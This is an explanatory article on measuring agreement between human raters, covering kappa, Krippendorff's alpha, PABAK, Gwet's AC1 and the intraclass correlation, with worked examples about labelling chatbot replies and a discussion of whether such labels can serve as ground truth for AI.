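# Low agreement between human raters on subjective tasks, and whether their labels can serve as ground truth for AI

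## What do agreement statistics measure?

Developers train and test many AI systems on labels from human raters. A rater might record whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, or which of two replies is better, and the developer then treats that label as the correct answer, which machine-learning researchers call the ground truth. Anyone who doubts a label for the number of people in a photograph can count again, but labels for harm, empathy or the quality of an argument cannot be checked this way. The usual evidence for such a label is that several raters, working independently, chose the same one. Agreement statistics measure how often they do.

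Psychologists and content analysts developed most agreement statistics between the 1950s and the 1970s, for tasks such as diagnosing patients and sorting text into categories. Researchers who build language datasets adopted one of them, kappa, in the second half of the 1990s, and it soon became their standard (Artstein and Poesio, 2008, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*). Scores on subjective tasks are often low, and how bad that is depends on what the statistics measure.

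### From five labels to one

In an invented example, a company wants to know how often its chatbot gives harmful replies. It samples 100 replies, writes a page of instructions and hires crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. Five workers label each reply "harmful" or "not harmful" without seeing one another's answers. For one reply, a blunt answer to a question about fasting for a week, three workers choose "harmful" and two choose "not harmful".

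The company takes the majority vote and records the fasting reply as "harmful". This aggregated label is the same one the dataset gives a reply that all five workers judged harmful. If the company later tests an automatic harm detector and it classifies the fasting reply as not harmful, that counts as an error, even though two of the five workers gave the same answer.

Percent agreement keeps some of the information about disagreement that the vote discards. For two raters, it is the share of items to which both give the same label. With more raters, only some may agree on an item, so the usual method, which Artstein and Poesio trace to the statistician Joseph Fleiss, is to count the pairs that agree. Five workers make ten pairs. On the fasting reply, the three who clicked "harmful" form three agreeing pairs and the other two form one, so four of the ten pairs agree, or 40%. A four-to-one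 split gives 60%. The average over all 100 replies is the percent agreement for the batch. With five workers and two labels, no reply can score below 40%, however confused the workers are, which suggests that the raw figure overstates their consistency.

### Correcting for chance

Raters can agree by chance. Two raters who label replies by flipping coins will agree on about half of them, and with three equally likely labels they would agree on about a third. Chance agreement is higher when one label is much more common than the others. In *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, Hallgren (2012) calculates that two raters who each give one label to a random 10% of cases and another label to the rest will agree 82% of the time. Comparing raw agreement percentages between studies therefore tells us little if the studies use different categories or have a different mix of labels.

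The standard remedy is to subtract the agreement that chance would produce and to divide by the most that anyone could have achieved above it:

$$\frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

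Two of the workers and the 100 replies can illustrate the calculation, with counts that Artstein and Poesio use for a different task. Worker A calls 30 replies harmful and worker B calls 40 harmful. They both say "harmful" on 20 replies and both say "not harmful" on 50, so observed agreement is 0.70. If each had assigned labels at random but kept their own rate of "harmful" labels, we would expect both to say "harmful" on 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 of the replies and "not harmful" on 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42. Expected agreement is therefore 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.54. The corrected figure is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.35, which means the observed agreement is about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

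That result depends on the model of chance. The calculation above is Cohen's kappa, which uses each rater's own label rates. Scott's pi, an older coefficient, pools the two raters' labels into one common rate and gives 0.34 on the same counts. S, which is older still, assumes that chance would use every label equally often and gives 0.40. In all three, expected agreement is a baseline for comparison and doesn't describe what workers do, since nobody reads a reply about fasting and then chooses a label at random. Artstein and Poesio note that the assumption of independent raters has drawn much criticism. The choice of baseline matters most when one label is rare, because expected agreement then climbs towards 1 and kappa can be low for raters who agree on almost everything.

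### Kappa, alpha and the ICC

Cohen's kappa suits two raters who both sort every item into unordered categories, such as "harmful" and "not harmful". Fleiss' kappa does the same job for more raters, provided that every item gets the same number of labels. (In spite of its name it generalises Scott's pi.)

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle any number of raters, missing labels, and data that are categories, ranks or numbers (Krippendorff, 2011, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*). Because it allows missing labels, it is convenient for crowd work, where most workers see only a fraction of the items. In Krippendorff's simplest example, two observers make a yes-or-no judgement on ten items and disagree on four, or 40%. Of their twenty labels, fourteen are of one kind and six of the other, so two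 labels drawn at random would differ 44.2% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.400/0.442, or 0.095, which means the observers agreed barely more than expected by chance.

On a rating scale, alpha can count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 1 and 2. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four observers give twelve items values from 1 to 5, with some values missing. For these same labels, alpha is 0.743 if the analyst treats the values as unordered categories, 0.815 if as ranks and 0.849 if as numbers. Alpha can also differ from kappa, even for two raters with no missing labels, because it pools the raters' labels as Scott's pi does. On the 100 replies above the difference is trivial, with alpha at 0.344 and kappa at 0.348. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures for language data, calls the two equivalent in this case.

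The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores, such as ratings of harm from 1 to 7. It compares how much scores vary between items with how much they vary between raters of the same item. The ICC has several forms, and *Intraclass correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979) describes six of them.

### Reliability, for one rater and for several

The ICC rests on an idea from psychological testing that each score is the sum of a true score and an error. If the errors are uncorrelated with the true scores, the variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean) is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the share of the total variance that comes from the true scores. In Hallgren's illustration, a reliability of 0.80 means that 80% of the variance in the ratings comes from real differences between the things rated and 20% from error.

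*A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) gives an invented example in which the measurements are how far six people can bend a joint of the lower spine. The true angles have a variance of 9.6 and the errors a variance of 12.8, so reliability is 9.6 / (9.6 + 12.8) = 0.43. In real data the true values are unknown, so analysts estimate their variance from what different raters' scores have in common. "True score" in this theory means only the part of a score that would remain if there were no errors. Near-identical items have little true variance, so the same raters can look unreliable on them and reliable on a more varied batch.

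Averaging several ratings changes the fraction. If the errors are independent, the average of five ratings has a fifth of the error variance of a single rating and all of the true variance. In Koo and Li's example, averaging five such measurements per person would raise reliability from 0.43 to 9.6 / (9.6 + 2.56) = 0.79, though no single measurement would be any better. In general, if one rater has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ raters has reliability $kr / (1 + (k-1)r)$, known as the Spearman–Brown formula. In *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, listeners judged recordings of emotional speech in Bangla, and the ICC was 0.751 for one listener and 0.99 for the average of the panel.

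Both figures are correct, but they apply to different labels. Suppose the company has five workers judge 100 replies as a check and then sends 10,000 more replies to one worker each. The single-rater figure applies to the 10,000, as Hallgren's advice for such designs implies. Even when five workers judge every reply, the averaged figure applies to the share of workers who clicked "harmful", not to the majority vote. A majority vote reduces that share to one of two labels, and a new panel of five could easily turn the fasting reply's three-to-two vote into two-to-three.

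### When every rater agrees and every rater is wrong

Averaging labels cancels only the errors that raters don't share. Suppose a parent asks the company's chatbot whether honey will help a six-month-old's cough, and the chatbot recommends a teaspoon. The reply is polite and sounds like a familiar home remedy, so all five workers click "not harmful". They agree perfectly, but the label is wrong, because honey can cause botulism, a dangerous form of poisoning, in babies under a year old. Adding fifty more workers who didn't know this would keep agreement at 100% without correcting the label.

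The example separates reliability, the extent to which repeated or independent ratings give the same result, from validity, the extent to which a label captures what it is meant to capture. Artstein and Poesio illustrate the difference with two witnesses who share a prejudice and give matching but false accounts. Instructions, like shared ignorance, can lead raters to agree on wrong labels. If the company told its workers to mark every reply that contains a swear word as harmful, agreement would rise close to 100%, but the labels would measure swearing instead of harm. James also warns that crude or biased guidelines can produce high agreement.

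The link between low agreement and validity is less settled. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition for validity: if raters are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not fit the data. James allows for another explanation, that the item is ambiguous or that people read it differently for good reasons. The first view is based on the assumption that each item has one correct label. The honey reply plainly does, so a rater who disagrees with a paediatrician about it has made a mistake, but it is much less obvious that the fasting reply does.

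### "Moderate", "good" and other verbal bands

Authors seldom report a coefficient without adding a word to describe it, and they usually take that word from one of a few published scales.

The best-known scale for interpreting kappa comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They called values below 0 poor, those up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They described these divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted patients' records into four grades of certainty about multiple sclerosis. The neurologists gave the same grade to 64 of the 149 Winnipeg patients, for a kappa of about 0.21. Later papers have kept the cutoffs but changed some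 of the labels. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine*, for example, uses "good" for substantial and "excellent" for almost perfect.

Krippendorff's 1980 cut-offs are stricter and concern what a researcher may conclude. According to Hallgren, they mean that researchers should discount conclusions when the coefficient is below 0.67, draw tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.80, and draw definite ones only above 0.80. For the ICC, Hallgren gives psychologist Domenic Cicchetti's 1994 bands: poor below 0.40, fair from 0.40, good from 0.60 and excellent from 0.75. Koo and Li's bands are stricter: poor below 0.50, moderate up to 0.75, good up to 0.90 and excellent above that.

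The table applies all four sets of terms to the same values. It compares only the terms, because a kappa and an ICC of the same size don't mean the same thing.

| Value | Landis and Koch | Krippendorff's cut-offs | Cicchetti's bands | Koo and Li |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | fair | discount | poor | poor |
| 0.45 | moderate | discount | fair | poor |
| 0.56 | moderate | discount | fair | moderate |
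| 0.70 | substantial | tentative | good | moderate |
| 0.78 | substantial | tentative | excellent | good |
| 0.85 | almost perfect | definite | excellent | good |

The row for 0.56 comes from Hallgren's worked example, in which three raters sort twelve people by whether they have depression now, had it in the past or never had it. The three pairs of raters agree on eight, eight and ten people, and their kappas average 0.56. This value counts as moderate agreement under Landis and Koch's guidelines but is too low to keep the variable under Krippendorff's.

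People also mix up the scales. The Bangla speech paper calls its single-listener ICC of 0.751 "good" and credits Koo and Li. That is the right label on their scale, but the paper prints Cicchetti's bands, on which 0.751 is "excellent".

None of these cutoffs comes from a proof or from a study of how much error a given use can tolerate. According to Hallgren, Krippendorff based his on his own experience of content analysis and accepted that the right level varies with the study. Koo and Li state that the ICC has no standard value for acceptable reliability. They offer their bands for studies with at least 30 varied items and three raters, and recommend applying them to the confidence interval rather than the single estimate, so they would rate an ICC of 0.93 with an interval from 0.88 to 0.97 "good to excellent". Under another convention, which *Measuring what matters in healthcare* takes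 from the COSMIN criteria for health questionnaires, values of 0.70 or higher are acceptable. Some researchers would drop fixed thresholds for complex or subjective tasks. James cites a proposal by Wong and colleagues to compare agreement with the level reached when the same labelling task is repeated.

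## Why can raters agree on most items and still get a low kappa?

When one label is rare, the agreement expected by chance is very high. Two raters can therefore choose the same label for more than nine items in ten and still get a kappa below Krippendorff's cut-off for even tentative conclusions. Statisticians disagree about whether such a low value is a defect of kappa or a valid sign that the labels are unreliable.

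### Two batches with 92% agreement

Suppose two of the chatbot company's workers label two batches of 100 replies each. The everyday batch comes from ordinary conversations, in which harmful replies are rare. The stress-test batch comes from prompts that the company wrote to provoke harm, and about half of its replies are harmful. The workers agree on 92 of the 100 replies in each batch.

| | Everyday batch | Stress-test batch |
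|---|---|---|
| Both workers say "harmful" | 2 | 46 |
| Both say "not harmful" | 90 | 46 |
| Only worker A says "harmful" | 4 | 4 |
| Only worker B says "harmful" | 4 | 4 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| PABAK | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

In the everyday batch, each worker says "harmful" six times. If they had assigned those six labels at random, we would expect both to say "harmful" on 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036 of the replies and both to say "not harmful" on 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836, for an expected agreement of 0.8872. Their actual agreement of 0.92 is only 0.0328 higher, out of a possible 0.1128, so kappa is 0.0328 / 0.1128 = 0.29. In the stress-test batch, each worker uses each label 50 times, so expected agreement is 0.50. Actual agreement is again 0.92, which is 0.42 higher, so kappa is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84.

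### The two paradoxes

When one label dominates, raters can agree on most items and still get a low kappa. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this in 1990 as the first of two kappa paradoxes. The second is that kappa can be higher when two raters use a label at different rates than when they use it equally often. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) compares how several statistics behave under both paradoxes.

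A made-up example illustrates the second paradox. Two workers label 100 replies and agree on 60, calling 45 harmful and 15 not harmful. If the 40 disagreements split evenly, so that each worker alone says "harmful" 20 times, kappa is 0.12. If worker A says "harmful" in all 40, kappa roughly doubles to 0.25, although the workers still agree on the same 60 replies.

Two indices that Ted Byrt and colleagues proposed in 1993 make it possible to see both effects in one formula. The prevalence index, $PI$, is the number of items that both raters label "yes" minus the number that both label "no", divided by the total. The bias index, $BI$, is the difference between the raters' rates of "yes". (Bias here means only that one rater uses the label more often.) With some algebra, expected agreement for two labels becomes $(1 + PI^2 - BI^2)/2$, and kappa becomes

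$$\kappa = \frac{(2A_o - 1) - PI^2 + BI^2}{1 - PI^2 + BI^2}$$

where $A_o$ is again the observed agreement. A large prevalence index raises expected agreement and lowers kappa. A large bias index does the reverse. In the everyday batch, $PI$ is (2 − 90)/100 = −0.88 and $BI$ is 0, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.7744) / (1 − 0.7744), which is 0.29 again.

Shankar and Bangdiwala regard the second paradox as plainly undesirable, but kappa's behavior here is partly defensible. When all 40 disagreements go the same way, worker A has flagged every reply that worker B flagged, plus 40 more. The two may well rank the replies identically and differ only in how bad a reply must be before they click "harmful", which the company could fix with clearer instructions. Changing that threshold wouldn't reconcile workers whose disagreements run in both directions. Still, if the company wants to know whether it can swap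 one worker for the other, a gap of 40 percentage points between their flagging rates shouldn't improve the score.

Scott's pi pools the two workers' labels, which sets the bias term $BI$ to zero and gives a coefficient of 0.12 for both versions of the 60% batch.

Byrt and colleagues' prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets both indices to zero, which leaves $2A_o - 1$. This is equivalent to replacing the two counts of agreement in the table with their average, and doing the same with the two counts of disagreement. In the everyday batch, the agreement counts of 2 and 90 both become 46. The adjusted table is the same as the stress-test batch's, so both batches get a PABAK of 0.84.

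For two labels, PABAK is the same as the older coefficient S, and both are just percent agreement on a different scale. The workers agreed on 92% of replies, which converts directly to a PABAK of 0.84. James regards S as less suitable when some labels are much more common than others.

### Gwet's AC1

*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports that the statistician Kilem Gwet objects to kappa because its expected agreement can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, when with two labels it should never exceed 0.5. He assumes that raters know the right label for some items and guess on the rest. A guess between two labels matches the other rater's label half the time, so even if every label involved guessing, chance agreement would be 0.5.

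Gwet uses the mix of labels to estimate how often raters guess. If $q$ is the average share of "harmful" labels, his estimate of the share of items that involve guessing is $4q(1-q)$. This is 1 when the labels split evenly and approaches 0 as the labels become all the same. Half of the guesses agree by chance, so expected agreement is $2q(1-q)$, which AC1 uses in the same formula as kappa. In the everyday batch, $q$ is 0.06, expected agreement is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.1128, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.1128) / (1 − 0.1128) = 0.91.

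Kappa's expected agreement for this batch was 0.8872, which adds up to exactly 1 with AC1's, because with two labels AC1's expected agreement is always one minus that of Scott's pi. As harmful replies become rarer, kappa's expected agreement rises towards 1 and AC1's falls towards 0, so the two statistics differ most when one label is much more common than the other.

Kappa and Gwet's AC1 often differ enough to put the same ratings in different categories on Landis and Koch's scale. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, four pairs of raters diagnosed schizoid personality disorder and agreed on 88% to 100% of cases. Their kappas were 0.565, 0.600, 0.737 and 1.000, and their AC1 values were 0.757, 0.840, 0.820 and 1.000. The first pair's agreement is "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. But *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological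 studies* warns that the two statistics aren't comparable and that Landis and Koch's categories for kappa are inappropriate for AC1.

### How often the workers agree on "harmful"

The company is labelling the everyday batch to find harmful replies, so it matters how often the workers agree about those. Each worker labelled six replies "harmful", and they agreed on two of them. Four of the twelve "harmful" labels are therefore on replies that both workers flagged, so agreement on "harmful" is 4/12, or one third. By the same calculation, agreement on "not harmful" is 180/188, or 96%. In the stress-test batch, both figures are 92%.

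Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended reporting these two figures separately to address the paradoxes. In the everyday batch, they show that the low kappa reflects real disagreement about which replies to flag. If worker A flags a reply, the odds are two to one that worker B does not. PABAK and AC1 don't show this disagreement because the 90 harmless replies dominate both scores.

Kappa is close to one third, the rate of agreement on "harmful", because that label is rare. If two raters each label a fraction $q$ of items "harmful", the probability that an item given that label by one rater also gets it from the other is $q + \kappa(1-q)$. When $q$ is small, this probability is close to kappa. Here $q$ is 0.06 and kappa is 0.29, so the probability is 0.06 + 0.29 × 0.94 = 0.33.

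Suppose the company replaces worker B with someone who clicks "not harmful" every time without reading. Worker A still flags six replies, so agreement rises from 92% to 94%. PABAK rises from 0.84 to 0.88 and AC1 from 0.91 to 0.94, but kappa drops from 0.29 to 0. Under Gwet's model, raters hardly ever guess in a batch with almost no "harmful" labels, but a worker who isn't paying attention can produce the same pattern.

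Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend another statistic, B, partly because it stays close to observed agreement when one label dominates. Its numerator is the sum of the squared agreement counts for each label, and its denominator is the sum of the products of the two raters' totals for each label. B has the same weakness, since it is 0.91 for the everyday batch and rises to 0.94 with the lazy worker.

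### Should prevalence be adjusted away?

The best argument for adjusting kappa is that it can change even when the raters' accuracy stays the same. Suppose two workers each mislabel 5% of harmful replies and 5% of harmless ones, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 90.5% of replies regardless of how many are harmful, but their kappa will be 0.81 if half are harmful and 0.45 if only 5% are. Someone comparing the two kappas might conclude that the second dataset had worse workers, when only the share of harmful replies differed. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) describes kappa as biased under these conditions and favours AC1.

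I don't think the example settles the matter, though, because the labels did get worse.

A batch of 2,000 replies at the 5% rate includes 100 harmful ones. Each worker correctly flags 95 of these and wrongly flags 95 of the 1,900 harmless ones, so half of the "harmful" labels are mistakes. In a balanced batch, only one in twenty would be. The workers are equally accurate in both cases, but a developer who trains a harm detector on the rare-label batch gets a much larger share of mislabeled examples of harm, and the fall in kappa reflects that.

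Whether to adjust kappa therefore depends on the purpose. PABAK is reasonable for comparing how often raters match across batches with different mixes of labels. But a high PABAK is poor evidence that a dataset's rare labels are dependable, and with harm labels, that is usually what a reader wants to know. For data with more than two labels, *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends calculating the coefficient for each category as well as overall.

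Kappa also becomes very imprecise when positives are few. The everyday batch contains only two replies that both workers flagged. If they had disagreed on one of those, kappa would have been 0.13, and if they had both flagged one more of the disputed replies, it would have been 0.42. The remedy is to label more harmful replies, because a different formula can't supply the missing evidence. James cites work by Klie and colleagues showing that many dataset papers report kappa-type coefficients without taking label imbalance into account, which gives readers too little to judge the results by.

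### Paper reviews, chatbots and privacy

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists judge individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. One question was whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently judged the same criticisms.

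| Correctness of criticisms | Judged twice | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| AI-written | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the gap between kappa and AC1 to the kappa paradox and use AC1 as their main measure. They call the AC1 values "almost perfect", which is Landis and Koch's term for kappa. But the figures imply that at least one expert called about 98 of the human-written criticisms incorrect, while both did so for only about 11, so the two experts would give largely different lists of incorrect human criticisms. For the AI-written criticisms, the counts are about 67 and 25. The experts therefore agreed far more often on which AI-written criticisms were incorrect, a difference that is obvious from kappa but barely visible in AC1.

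Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) report a more extreme case in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*. Professional raters judged whether chatbot messages showed various human-like behaviours, with three raters for each of 924 dialogue turns. For explicit references to a relationship between the chatbot and the user, the raters agreed 95.57% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.101. These figures imply that only about 2.5% of the labels were "present". When one rater marked such a reference, another rater of the same message agreed only about 12% of the time.

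For empathy, alpha was almost the same, 0.111, but the raters agreed only 55.57% of the time, little more than the 50% expected from coin flips. Ibrahim and colleagues give label imbalance as a reason for low alphas in their data. That fits the relationship references, where PABAK would be 0.91, but it can't explain empathy, where PABAK would be 0.11, the same as alpha. The adjustment makes no difference for empathy because the raters used "present" and "absent" about equally often.

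Comparing a coefficient with PABAK in this way is a useful check when someone blames a low kappa on the paradox. In *SkillPrivus* (Fernandez-Espinosa, Ngong and colleagues, 2026), three doctoral students and an automated auditing system judged whether add-ons for AI assistants handled personal data appropriately in 311 operations. Pairs of students agreed 83.4% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.478. The system agreed with the students 83.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.346. Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues attribute the moderate kappas partly to the paradox, because most judgements were "appropriate", and partly to borderline cases.

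PABAK for the students would be about 0.67, so the imbalance accounts for some of the shortfall. But it doesn't make the system equivalent to another student. Raw agreement is almost identical for the system and the students, so the system's lower kappa means that more of its agreement would be expected by chance, given how common one label is.

### HyEnA, where rare labels are not the excuse

In the spring of 2020 more than 26,000 Dutch citizens commented on proposals for relaxing COVID-19 restrictions. Researchers had a month to advise the government and could read less than 8% of the comments. *A Hybrid Intelligence Method for Argument Mining* (van der Meer, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) uses the comments to test HyEnA, a method in which crowd workers and software together extract the main arguments from a large set of opinions. The test covered three proposals: letting young people meet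 in small groups, lifting restrictions for people who were immune, and reopening hospitality and entertainment.

For each proposal, five workers read 51 opinions apiece, which software had picked for variety and clarity, and wrote down the arguments they found. Other workers then assigned topics to each argument from a list of 12 to 14. Next, workers judged whether pairs of arguments made a similar point. Software chose the most informative pairs for them to judge, filled in the labels for the rest, and grouped similar arguments together. ChatGPT then wrote one argument to represent each group. To evaluate the result, seven workers judged whether each argument matched an opinion that HyEnA had linked to it, and the majority decided.

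The majority accepted 80% of HyEnA's matches, compared with 56% for an earlier automatic method. HyEnA also recovered 25 of the 30 arguments six experts had found and added ten they had missed. The workers read 765 opinions in total, while the experts had read an estimated 3,000.

Agreement between the workers varied widely by task. Averaged over the three proposals, PABAK was 0.81 for assigning topics, 0.34 for comparing arguments and 0.36 for matching arguments to opinions. PABAK is twice the raw agreement rate, minus one, so raw agreement was about 90%, 67% and 68%.

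Rare labels cannot have caused the two low values. PABAK contains no prevalence term, and Fleiss' kappa would have been the same or lower without van der Meer and colleagues' adjustment. In the matching task, "match" was also a common label, since it was the majority label for more than half of the pairs.

The high value for topics deserves more suspicion because most topics don't apply to a given argument, so most labels were probably "no". By Hallgren's calculation, workers who ticked one box in ten at random would still have agreed 82% of the time, for a PABAK of 0.64. Some of the gap between 0.81 and 0.34 may therefore come from the rarity of ticks rather than from topics being easier to assign.

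van der Meer and colleagues offer two explanations for the low agreement. One is difficulty: comparing arguments is demanding, and lay workers may not have kept to the definition of similarity that they were given. The other is that workers saw the arguments with little context, so their own perspective or background may have influenced how they read them.

They found some evidence for the first explanation in the matching task. Opinions were considerably longer where the workers disagreed, while arguments were about the same length either way. A long opinion may contain several arguments, and a worker can easily overlook the one in question. Language may also have made the task harder, since the workers read machine translations from Dutch and 76.7% of them were not native English speakers.

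The second explanation remains untested. van der Meer and colleagues recorded the workers' age, sex and native language but left it to future work to check whether any of these predicted their labels. The finding about length does not rule out background, because a long opinion also gives people more to interpret differently. To separate difficulty from perspective, a study must be able to distinguish hard items from stable differences between raters.

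Individual labels can change a good deal even when the overall share of each label stays about the same. Van der Meer and colleagues had new workers match opinions to the arguments as the first group of workers had written them, before ChatGPT reworded them. The share of matches was 76.5% with the rewording and 78.9% without it, but the two sets of majority labels for the same opinions agreed with a kappa of only 0.255. This kappa doesn't reflect inconsistency alone, because "match" was common, which lowers kappa, and the wording of the arguments had also changed.

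### Rarity also changes what raters do

Rarity affects people as well as the arithmetic. They tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in airport baggage screening and radiology.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied the effect in a task with a right answer. Students decided whether each image of a white blood cell showed a blast cell, which in this task meant a cancerous one. Three specialists had supplied the true labels. The students knew how common blast cells were in each block of images. As blast cells became rarer, the students missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. When 10% of the images showed blast cells, the average student missed 51.1% of them.

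Majority votes reduced errors in most conditions, but at 10% prevalence they increased misses. If each person spots a blast cell with probability $p$, and people err independently, a majority of three spots it with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$. This is higher than $p$ only when $p$ is above one half. With $p$ at 0.489, three votes would raise the miss rate from 51.1% to 51.6%, and more votes would raise it further, because adding voters makes the majority more likely to give the most common answer, which here was wrong.

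Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 workers on a medical labelling platform. Blast cells appeared in 20% of the images that needed labels. The platform mixed in feedback images, which had known answers, and told workers whether they had labelled those correctly. When 20% of the feedback images showed blast cells, individual workers missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blast cells in the images that needed labels. When half of the feedback images showed blast cells, workers missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

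The crowd improved most when workers gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers and the researchers used the images with known answers to correct each worker's probabilities, then the crowd's average. When 20% of the feedback images showed blast cells, this method cut the crowd's miss rate to about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%.

As with the honey reply, agreement statistics cannot reveal this kind of shared error. Epping and colleagues didn't test whether raters become similarly reluctant to say "harmful" or "empathetic" when such replies are rare. If they do, the remedy is harder to apply. A company can probably make workers flag more by raising the share of harmful replies in its practice examples, but without known answers it can't tell when they are flagging the right number.

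## Why does the ICC come out low for subjective ratings?

The ICC can be low because the raters disagree a lot or because the items differ very little. The ICC alone doesn't show which, so one has to look at the variances it is calculated from. Low values are common on subjective tasks, even among specialists. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), psychiatrists' ratings of chatbot replies had a pooled ICC of 0.269.

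### The parts of a score

Suppose the company drops its yes-or-no question and asks the same five workers to score the harmfulness of all 100 replies from 1 to 7. Under the usual model, the score that worker $j$ gives to reply $i$ is the sum of four parts:

$$x_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

$\mu$ is the overall mean, and $a_i$ is how far above or below it reply $i$'s average score would be if a very large number of workers scored it. Those workers could all be wrong, as with the honey reply, so $a_i$ isn't necessarily the reply's real harmfulness. Rater severity, $b_j$, is worker $j$'s steady tendency to score higher or lower than others. The residual, $e_{ij}$, is everything else. If the overall mean is 3, the fasting reply is one point above it, the worker tends to score half a point low, and the residual is +0.5, the worker gives the reply a score of $3 + 1 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 4$.

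Differences in severity between raters are easy to see in real data. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored how far chatbots had got in recognising a user's delusions. One rater's scores averaged 2.47, while the other three averaged between 2.09 and 2.21. The residual is harder to interpret because it mixes a rater's settled opinion of a particular reply with passing influences such as tiredness, and a single round of scoring can't separate them.

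If the parts are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the scores. Let the item variance $\sigma_I^2$ be 0.30, the rater variance $\sigma_R^2$ 0.20 and the residual variance $\sigma_E^2$ 0.50. These sum to 1, so each is also its share of the total variance.

### Six ICCs from the same variances

Shrout and Fleiss's six forms of the ICC differ in what counts as error and in whether the label is a single score or an average. The first number in their notation stands for the design, and the second stands for the number of scores averaged.

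| Form | Who scores the items | One score | Average of $k$ scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(1) | Different raters for each item | $\dfrac{\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_W^2}$ | $\dfrac{\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_W^2/k}$ |
| ICC(2) | The same raters for every item, as a sample of possible raters | $\dfrac{\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_R^2 + \sigma_E^2}$ | $\dfrac{\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_I^2 + (\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_E^2)/k}$ |
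| ICC(3) | The same raters for every item, and no others matter | $\dfrac{\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_E^2}$ | $\dfrac{\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_E^2/k}$ |

For the company's workers, ICC(2,1) is 0.30 / 1.00 = 0.30 and ICC(3,1) is 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375. If the company averages the five scores for each reply, ICC(2,5) is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.14) = 0.68 and ICC(3,5) is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. All four values come from the same 500 scores, so a paper that reports an ICC of 0.75 may have no better raters than one that reports 0.30.

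ICC(1) suits crowd work where a new set of workers rates each reply. When every worker sees only one reply, an analyst can't separate severity from the residual, so $\sigma_W^2$, the variance of scores within an item, includes both. If the company assigns workers at random, $\sigma_W^2$ is 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70, and ICC(1,1) is 0.30, the same as ICC(2,1). *SCRIBE* (2026) explains that this value is also the expected correlation between two single raters.

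ICC(3) leaves out differences in how strictly workers score. That makes sense if the same five workers score everything and the company only wants to rank the replies, because a strict worker shifts every reply's score by the same amount. It overstates agreement if different workers score different replies, since one reply may then look safer than another only because a lenient worker scored it. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) uses ICC(2,1) for automated graders, arguing that a benchmark needs judges who give the same scores, not just the same ranking. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) uses ICC(3) to report the consistency of a fixed panel of three annotators, so its figures don't extend to other annotators.

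The choice between consistency and absolute agreement can change the ICC a great deal. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), which evaluates language models as judges of mental-health chatbots, reports both. Its consistency measure, ICC(C,1), has the same formula as ICC(3,1), and its absolute-agreement measure, ICC(A,1), has the same formula as ICC(2,1). For empathy and helpfulness, consistency ranged from 0.73 to 0.91 and absolute agreement from 0.29 to 0.74. The judges ranked the chatbots similarly but used different parts of the scale.

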